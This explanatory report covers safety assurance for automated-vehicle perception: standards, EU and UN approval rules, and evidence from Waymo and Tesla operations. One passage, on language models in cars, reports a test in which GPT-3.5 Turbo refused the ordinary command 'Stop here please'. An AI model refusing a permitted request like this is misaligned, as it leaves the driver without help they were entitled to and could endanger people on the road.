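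The narrow ODD excludes rain, darkness, low sun, other traffic, groups of people, and a child running out from between parked cars. SMIRK may not detect that it has left the ODD. An early version of the autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not distinguish shapes from pedestrians. The final version examines only the area around a detected pedestrian, so it has nothing to check if fog hides the pedestrian from the detector.

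### Later use of SMIRK

Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) later extended the data to groups of pedestrians in *PCICF*, because they thought the original scenarios, with one pedestrian each, did not represent city junctions well enough. Their dataset, MoreSMIRK, has up to three people crossing from either side or from both. Four group arrangements from each side give eight one-way patterns. Pairing each arrangement from one side with each from the other, at six different delays, gives another 96, for a total of 104.

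Gu and colleagues use these patterns to describe real traffic. Their software detects pedestrians in a video, converts their movements into a barcode-like pattern, and searches MoreSMIRK for the most similar entries. They tested it on PIE, a collection of real recordings from Canada that includes more than 150 labelled crossing videos, and report that it can classify crossings even when groups merge or split.

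This helps developers find particular situations in large collections of recordings, including ones missing from their own test data. It does not extend SMIRK's safety case to groups of pedestrians. For instance, the rule that a rejected object stays rejected relies on the scene containing only one object. With several pedestrians, the software would have to track which one it had rejected, or a single rejection could stop it from braking for the others.

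## Standards and approval rules

SMIRK's developers could choose their own limits because the system will never run in a real car. A manufacturer putting a perception component on the road works with technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, and with binding approval rules. Both mostly let developers choose an error rate but require them to justify it. The clearest exception is a European rule on recognising speed limits.

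### The voluntary standards

| Document | What developers produce for perception | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Safety requirements with ASIL ratings, analyses and tests for malfunctions | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Lists of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, acceptance criteria, validation results | First edition, 2022, after a 2019 specification |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for the AI and its data, test reports, an assurance argument | Published in December 2024, due for revision |
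| ISO/TS 5083 | A safety argument for the whole automated driving system | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing mandatory; it classifies uses and types of AI | Published in 2024; ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the successor project |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that covers a long list of topics | Third edition, 2023 |

None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for recognising signs or pedestrians. ISO 26262 gives numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at ASIL D. These targets do not apply when a network misreads a sign on working hardware.

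UL 4600 comes from the American safety organisation UL and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including sensors, training data and changes in the ODD, but developers can instead explain why a topic does not apply. Independent assessors then check the argument, and the standard does not require a driving test.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 applies to AI in all industries and classifies it by the task it performs and by how well existing safety standards fit the technology. For Class I technology, an existing standard such as ISO 26262 is sufficient. A pedestrian detector is unlikely to qualify for Class I, because Salay and Czarnecki found that most of the verification methods in ISO 26262 do not work on a neural network.

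### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides the scenarios in an ODD into four areas, which Patel and colleagues number as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. For a car that fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Developers describe the function and its ODD.
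2. They identify the hazard, which is that the car drives on towards a person, and evaluate the risk.
3. They look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and find that low sun washes out the contrast.
4. They change the design, for example by adding radar, lowering the speed in low sun or excluding low sun from the ODD.
5. They verify the change in known scenarios with low sun. If the remaining risk is acceptable, these scenarios move from Area 2 to Area 1.
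6. They validate the car in varied driving and simulation to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of.
7. They decide whether to release the car, and monitor it afterwards.

Step 6 is the hardest because testers cannot list scenarios they do not know. They can, however, use the number of triggering conditions they have met only once to estimate how likely they are to meet a new one. Suppose test drives cover 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, and ten triggering conditions occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, puts the probability that the next encounter involves a new condition at about 10/100,000, or one in 10,000. The estimate relies on the test drives resembling normal use, and it does not predict how dangerous the new conditions will be.

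Developers also need an acceptance criterion to decide when they have searched enough. ISO 21448 requires one but lets them set its value, so two manufacturers can follow the same seven steps and stop at very different levels of risk.

### Which standard applies to which part

According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends two older standards for AI, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It covers AI in all series-production road vehicles except mopeds, including AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. The vehicle-level standards still cover hazard analysis. One of these, ISO/TS 5083, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving in its Annex B.

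Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the trained model and ISO 26262 to conventional software, even when that software is part of the AI system. Functions with complex sensors also need ISO 21448. In a sign reader, for example, ISO 26262 would cover the code that resizes the camera image, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that reads the sign.

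The division is less clear for causes of error. If the network misreads signs in low sun, developers can record low sun as a triggering condition under ISO 21448 and the lack of low-sun training images as a data problem under ISO/PAS 8800. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different remedies, so the developers have to keep the two records consistent. Otherwise, one team may exclude low sun from the ODD while another is still collecting images of it.

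Skoglund and colleagues apply the standards to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. They add a simple conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous outputs. Most safety requirements can move from the network to the monitor, but only if the monitor can handle every dangerous failure of the network. No simple measurement reveals every person a pedestrian detector misses, so many of the safety requirements must stay with its network.

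### ISO/PAS 8800 from requirement to evidence

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), in January 2025. It uses the stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues also describe, with the same limits, including correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 m.

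| Phase | Main outputs under ISO/PAS 8800 | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Definition of the inputs, safety requirements, known weaknesses | ODD description, image format, three limits for stop signs |
| Design | Architecture, development process, the component itself | Limit on average precision, a YOLO detector, a log of decisions |
| Data | Data requirements, safety analysis of the data, evidence for each step | Five requirements, about 52,000 German images |
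| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated system, validation report | Independent test images, tests in artificial haze |

The limits start from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing one sign. For instance, if a car passes 100 stop signs every 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one every 10,000 miles, the permissible probability is one in 1,000. The system's architects then decide how many frames the car needs to recognise a sign reliably, and how far from the sign it must do so to stop comfortably.

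This is a sound way to derive a limit, but Hawkins gives neither the number of misses allowed nor the number of signs. Readers therefore cannot check whether 95% of frames is enough.

The requirement for false detections is ambiguous. Where no stop sign exists, the component must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99% of such frames must be free of false detections. It could also mean that the component must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow it to report one with 98% confidence in every frame. An assessor would have to settle the meaning before looking at any test results.

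Evidence can fall short of a requirement that looks precise. One data requirement is to have an equal number of samples of every sign in Britain's traffic sign regulations. The data have 43 classes of German signs, far fewer than the British regulations define. The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards some of the many speed-limit images, which balances the classes but does not add the missing British signs.

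The data set's size and number of classes match GTSRB. If the images come from GTSRB, they are cropped daytime pictures, unsuitable for training a detector that has to find signs in whole street scenes and in the dark.

The difficult cases in the verification data include combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. For the artificial fog test, the testers use DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification. The chosen model meets the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

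This test is meant to show that the detector recognises stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. But a haze level of 0.5 is a setting in image-editing software. To connect it to the claim, the team would need to know the equivalent visibility in metres and how well people recognise stop signs at that visibility. Hawkins provides neither, so the most impressive number in the example does not yet support the claim about human drivers.

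Hawkins covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800 and describes a single pass through a process that developers should repeat. If verification shows that the detector fails in thick fog, for example, they can collect more data, change the design or restrict the ODD. An assessor could object to every gap above under ISO/PAS 8800's requirements for justification, but could not reject the detector for missing a certain number of signs, because the document sets no such limit.

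### Language models in vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general rather than particular methods. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are sufficient for large language models that help control a car. It presents a safety argument about delayed steering and concludes that the measures in both documents are incomplete for such models.

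A carmaker usually buys access to a language model that another company trained for general use. It does not choose the training data and often cannot inspect the model, so it cannot produce much of the evidence in the BSI example. ISO/PAS 8800 also has only a few short sections on value alignment, or making the AI behave according to human values and the system's intended purpose. It suggests, among other things, specifying values for the model. For a language model, this can amount to written instructions, and Feakins and colleagues note that nobody has tested that solution enough in safety-critical settings.

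They used Talk2Drive to illustrate the problems. This open-source software converts a driver's speech into text, passes it to a language model and carries out the command the model selects. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models that are no longer recent.

| Model | Average total delay | Longest total delay | Agreement with simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 57% |
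| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Not given | 105 s | 63% |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 m in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 km in 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another case, the speech software returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 still selected a change to the left lane.

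The keyword rules respond to "Please speed up" with a lane change, so a model that disagrees with them may be right, and the agreement figures can't be read as error rates. The speech software also transcribed each run differently, and 30 commands are too few to rank the models. The experiment does prove that such failures can happen, as Feakins and colleagues say. Their claim that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for vehicles goes further than the results, since they completed the test with only one such model and its delay could fall with different hardware or settings.

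Talk2Drive interprets speech, so the test provides little direct evidence about reading signs. But the difficulty with models trained elsewhere also applies to perception, because a carmaker that adapts a general vision-language model to recognise signs knows just as little about the model's original training data.

### Measured limits for recognising speed limits

Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) shows drivers the speed limit and either warns them or slows the car when they exceed it. The EU has required it in new car types since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets three tests for the part that determines the limit:

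| Test | Conditions | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical signs | At least three different signs, both ordinary and electronic | Correct limit on the display within 2 seconds after the car passes each sign |
| Signs that imply a limit, such as a crossed-out number | At least three different signs, both ordinary and electronic | Correct limit within 2 seconds after the car passes each sign |
| Driving on public roads | 400 km, with at least 25% each on urban roads, rural roads and motorways, and at least 15% in the dark | Correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and 80% on each type of road |

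In the first test, an independent technical service chooses and places the signs, and their positions must not be in the car's map. This prevents a car from passing if it has no way to detect temporary signs at roadworks. A camera is not mandatory, because the car may also receive the information from other vehicles. During the road drive, the system can also use map data, so that result does not measure the camera's accuracy.

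The signs must be undamaged, uncovered and of standard design, with a clear view for at least one second. The tests exclude blinding sun, fog, heavy rain and snow that affects visibility. Below 20 km/h, the car has 10 m instead of 2 seconds. The technical service can end the road drive after 300 km if the score has varied by no more than 5% over the last 50 km.

These pass limits are precise enough for anyone to repeat the test, but meeting them is weak evidence of a low error rate. Reading all three signs correctly gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 63% on the error probability. The road drive is scored by distance, so a missed sign matters more if the next one is far away. If 100 km of the route are urban, the system can show the wrong limit for 20 km of them and still pass. It could miss the signs for 40 school zones of 500 m each, provided it is right elsewhere. Showing 80 instead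 of 30 also counts the same as the reverse.

The manufacturer, the technical service and the approval authority agree on the route in advance. The regulation rules out an extreme choice of route, but the manufacturer could still drive the agreed route beforehand and correct the map.

The generous limits make sense because ISA only assists the driver, who remains responsible for the speed and can override the system or switch it off. A car travelling at 50 km/h is 28 m past a sign after two seconds. That delay is acceptable for displaying a speed limit but too long for responding to a stop sign. The Commission's rules also cover the period after approval. Manufacturers must maintain the system's reliability for at least 14 years and supply free map updates at least once a year for the first seven. They must also report how often drivers override the system or switch it off, but not how often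 it shows a wrong limit.

The regulation allows intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to switch itself off while an automated system monitors the road and controls the speed. The most specific legal test of sign recognition therefore need not apply to automated driving, even though no driver is there to notice a misread sign.

### EU approval of automated vehicles

Fully automated vehicles need type approval in the EU, which means that an authority approves the design before sale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes and automated valet parking. Lane keeping on motorways falls under UN Regulation 157 instead. That regulation requires perception systems to have a forward detection range of at least 46 m in cars that drive themselves at up to 60 km/h.

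Under the EU regulation, manufacturers describe the ODD, the sensors and how the vehicle detects and responds to objects. They choose nominal, critical and failure scenarios, state their acceptance criteria and show that the vehicle meets them. They also run a safety management system, a set of organisational procedures for managing risk over the vehicle's life. The regulation lists missed and false detections among the functional insufficiencies that must not cause unreasonable risk.

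Risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The regulation as adopted in 2022 gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers can use other measures if they justify them. It does not set what share of that risk may come from missed pedestrians, so manufacturers have to work that out with a calculation like the earlier one for stop signs.

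The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds more specific tests for valet parking. Cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. Testers put an object in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops. Other tests use moving objects, some hidden at first.

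The manufacturer specifies the object for the eight positions, called the smallest relevant object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. A manufacturer whose system cannot detect a crawling toddler could name a standing child instead, and the car would pass this test while violating the general duty to avoid collisions. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further tests, so the strictness of the test depends largely on whether the authority challenges the manufacturer's choice. Even if the system succeeded in all eight positions and the results were independent, the upper bound on its probability of failure would be 31%.

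Until 2026, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. That year, the EU amended its general approval rules to remove the limit for cars with driverless valet parking. The limit still applies to other driverless uses, so few people are exposed to any undiscovered perception error in those vehicles.

### The new UN rules

The UN has prepared two texts on automated driving because countries check vehicles in different ways. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 agreement, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 agreement, also suits countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States.

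The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the global regulation on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). It takes effect only when countries write it into their own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other text, draft UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the member countries of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will enter into force then unless more than a fifth of them object. A UNECE official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected this in January 2027.

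Manufacturers will have to operate an audited safety management system, record safety-related data and monitor vehicles on the road. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. For perception, meeting these criteria should require more evidence than SMIRK's developers had, since they did not compare their simulated radar and camera with real ones.

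According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft includes the principle that automated vehicles must drive no worse than a competent and careful person would. Gardner calls the global regulation performance-based, while Sidley notes that it does not rely on explicit performance metrics. Both descriptions are accurate because the regulation sets how well the vehicle must drive but leaves the measurement to the safety case.

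In the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts deliberately rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. China said its national regulation would build on the global text but add more detailed provisions. Approval authorities in different countries could also judge the same safety case differently. A guidance document for the UN's November session, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is meant to harmonise how they apply the rules and what evidence they expect.

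### Britain, the AI Act and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same human standard as the UN. The government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It planned to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than a comparison with average accident rates, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If careful and competent drivers caused half as many severe accidents per hour as the average, every error limit derived from accident statistics would also halve. Official statistics don't record how careful drivers were, so nobody can look up the actual rate. The standard is easier to apply to a single event. For example, a careful driver slows down when a parked van blocks the view, so an automated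 car that continues at full speed fails the standard whether or not a pedestrian steps out.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly does not apply directly to perception components in cars. Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval laws from most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Feakins and colleagues ask whether carmakers that install a general language model will have obligations under the Act. For safety components in approved vehicles, that will depend largely on these future rules.

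In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles later, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards set no limit on sign-reading errors in automated driving and do not require a safety case based on UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. A manufacturer may still write one, for example to prepare for a lawsuit, but it does not need a regulator to approve the argument.

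### Flexible processes or fixed tests

The main argument for flexibility is in ISO/PAS 8800, where ISO says it is impossible to set detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because AI applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Requirements for perception do vary widely. A parking function at walking pace can tolerate late detections that would be fatal on a motorway, and in the earlier example the permissible error rates for two kinds of sign differed by a factor of 200. A single legal limit would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. Manufacturers also have an incentive to optimise for a fixed test, and no practical test contains enough rare situations.

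However, a developer who sets the limit, collects the data and writes the argument can be too lenient with itself at each step. Two formal inspections failed to catch SMIRK's contradictory limits, and the published parts of Wayve's safety case contain no driving results. Process rules also assume that an authority has the staff and expertise to find such problems in thousands of pages. By contrast, anyone with a car, three signs and a stopwatch can check the first ISA test, and a manufacturer cannot use a written argument to excuse a wrong number on the display.

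Fixed tests are better than a safety case at catching a plainly bad component, but a safety case can address errors too rare to appear in a test. The valet parking rules combine the two, although they let the manufacturer choose the test object. Regulators could also prescribe how to measure errors without setting one limit for every vehicle. Manufacturers would then have to report misses per encounter with a physical sign or pedestrian, measured on data they had not seen before. They would give separate figures for night and bad weather and include an upper confidence bound.

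Such figures would make safety cases comparable. Under the illustrative limits used earlier, manufacturers could collect enough encounters with speed-limit signs, but they would need far more encounters with stop signs than an approval authority could observe before a car goes on sale.

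## Evidence from vehicles on public roads

Vehicles in service encounter far more signs and pedestrians than any pre-sale test includes. In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At one stop sign per mile, they would complete the three million encounters needed for the illustrative stop-sign limit in about ten days. But these encounters count as evidence only if someone knows which signs the component missed, and nobody labels most images from ordinary drives.

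### What operation adds

Operating a fleet reveals conditions that testers did not think of and shows how often known ones occur. An event that happens once in a million miles has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 miles of test driving, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it about twice a week. After a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind likely, partly because of the fleet's mileage.

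Roads and vehicles also change after release. A country introduces a new sign, a contractor closes a lane, or grit scratches a lens. Images recorded before the change can't show how the component handles it.

Driving on public roads mostly reveals perception errors that have visible consequences. If the perception component misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car drives on normally and nobody notices the error.

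### Finding the step that failed

A driving system can fail to detect an object, assign it the wrong class, predict its movement wrongly, or respond badly to a correct description. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so a detector with fewer misses would not have prevented the crash. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

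The outcome of a crash rarely shows which part of the driving system failed. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into a January 2026 crash that injured a child. To judge the car's perception, investigators need to know when the child became visible and when the software first detected the child.

### Glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) controls steering and speed while a driver supervises. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Because glare, fog and dust can blind cameras, Tesla added software meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal.

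In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not recognise the problem or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In the crashes that Tesla's answers revealed, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and the monitor therefore failed together, and the drivers may not have known they needed to intervene.

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the count is too low for part of the period, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

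In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. It covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and is the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asking for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. Investigators could use these figures to work out whether an earlier warning would have left enough time to brake.

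Outsiders have much less information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about the causes of the crashes.

NHTSA has so far been less concerned about braking for no visible reason, which phantom obstacles can cause. In July 2026 it closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

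### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. An older function makes the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus, so the car drove on to clear the way. This could happen even if the perception component recognised the bus, its lights and its stop arm correctly.

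Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall in December. The violations continued, and at least one had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A person supplied the wrong classification, so testing the network alone could not have revealed the problem.

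NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a citation requires someone to record the violation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

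### Floods, roadworks and school zones

Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 concern changes to the road. In one, the car could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the software detected something unusual but did not treat it as a reason to stop. In the other, the car could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy for the first problem, and restricted freeway driving for the second until it could release software that detects closed construction zones. In both cases it narrowed the ODD first, which is much faster than collecting data and retraining a network.

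NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA began evaluating the petition in October. If the allegation is true, the car may have missed the sign, misjudged whether the lower limit applied at that hour, or read everything correctly but planned too high a speed. The videos alone are unlikely to show which of these happened.

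### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
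|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published figures. The intervals are calculated from these counts on the assumption that crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly. The second assumption matters little because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

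The human baseline comes from police-reported crashes and mileage on ordinary streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make the robotaxis look much worse.

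Minor collisions are left out because human drivers often don't report them, while US rules require Waymo to report almost any contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those it reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Several choices affect the result:

- Waymo raises the human injury rate because police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.
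- A crash counts as serious only if the police report confirms it, and Waymo marks cases without a report as unknown. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.
- The baseline covers all drivers, not just careful and competent ones.
- Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, and none of its five cities has much snow.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the newest ones, so the age of the human-driven vehicles made little difference to the comparison.

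Waymo analyses its own fleet, but its crash counts come from federal filings that others can check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers in the same areas. This figure covers less severe crashes than Waymo's, so the two do not contradict each other.

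Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates. This method doesn't need mileage data, which most operators do not publish, so the study can include every company that files reports. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions while turning across oncoming traffic made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

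Jang also found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. At least one person was injured in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, 44% of those with passengers in the driverless car, and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles. Empty seats therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Having no one in the car reduces injuries but is not evidence of better perception.

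### Why few crashes do not prove a reliable camera

A crash requires a perception error that nothing else corrects. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, and they use detailed maps. For stop signs, the chain looks like this:

severe crashes = signs passed × camera miss rate × share of misses that nothing else catches × share of those that end in a severe crash

The table compares two hypothetical cameras, assuming that the fleet passed one stop sign per mile, or 271.3 million in all, and that one in 20 uncorrected misses led to a severe crash.

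| Camera misses | Other systems fail to catch | Severe crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sign in 1,000 | 1 miss in 13,600 | 1 |
| 1 sign in 1 million | 1 miss in 13.6 | 1 |

The first camera is 1,000 times worse, yet both fleets have the same crash record because lidar and the map catch the camera's errors. If a manufacturer relied on that record and put the first camera into a car without lidar or a map, the result could be disastrous. With FSD, the supervising driver catches the software's errors, so a low crash rate measures the driver and the software together.

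Other road users also prevent crashes. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the school-bus defect, so the defect does not appear in crash data. The total mileage also combines many software versions. At two million miles a week, the defective release drove roughly 16 million miles, about 6% of the total, so even a much more dangerous fault in that release could leave the average crash rate looking good.

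### From an anomaly to a new release

Developers use evidence from the road iteratively. Such evidence might be a car reporting a speed limit of 80 where a temporary sign at roadworks reads 30.

1. **Record the anomaly.** The car stores the images, all sensor data and the software version when something triggers a recording, such as hard braking, a mismatch with the map or a call to a remote assistant. Developers should also check a random sample of ordinary drives, because some errors trigger nothing.
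2. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the recording and compare the output of each step with what was really there. If the detector boxed the sign correctly and the classifier chose 80, more training images may help. If the classifier chose 30 and the software assigned the sign to another lane, they will not.
3. **Add data.** A search through the fleet's recordings shows how often the error occurs and supplies similar cases. Developers need many different physical signs, and must keep some of them out of training to test the correction.
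4. **Retrain** the network.
5. **Test for regressions**, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.
6. **Update the safety case.** The error may disprove an assumption, for example that temporary signs look like permanent ones. The developers then have to correct every claim that relies on it.

A lower total error count can hide regressions. Suppose the new version corrects 60 errors on 10,000 test signs and makes 20 new ones. It makes 40 fewer errors overall, but if most of the new ones misread a speed limit of 30 as 80, the update makes the car more dangerous. Regressions on rare signs are the hardest to find because a test contains few of those signs.

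Developers also need a fixed definition of "regression" to compare versions. NHTSA noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use the term as a measure of performance, and asked how Tesla defines it and whether the definition has changed.

Waymo took eight weeks to go from detecting the first known event to updating every car. Field monitoring picked up the event on 22 September 2025. Engineers found the cause in October, after the rate of such events had risen. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and every car had it by 17 November. This is fast for a vehicle defect. But the later violations suggest that Waymo corrected only one of several causes of the behaviour, so the record of a fix should name both the behaviour and the cause it removes.

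### When an update invalidates earlier evidence

Evidence stays valid after an update if the change cannot affect what the test measured.

| Change | Still valid | Needs renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained sign classifier | Hazard analysis, requirements, labelled images kept out of training | Test results, robustness tests, error bounds for the uncertainty wrapper, vehicle tests |
| New camera or lens | Hazard analysis, most requirements | Nearly every result from the old camera's images |
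| New prediction software | Tests of the perception component | Tests of the whole vehicle |
| Larger ODD | Results for the old conditions | Hazard analysis, data and tests for the new conditions |
| New map | Camera tests | Estimates of how many camera errors the map catches |

The third row is the school-bus case, in which an older function became dangerous when the predictions it received changed. Engineers could have missed the problem if they had retested only the part they had changed.

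Labelled recordings stay useful for longer than test results, because testers can run a new network on old images. They stop being useful for testing once developers train on them. This also applies to the images of the anomaly itself.

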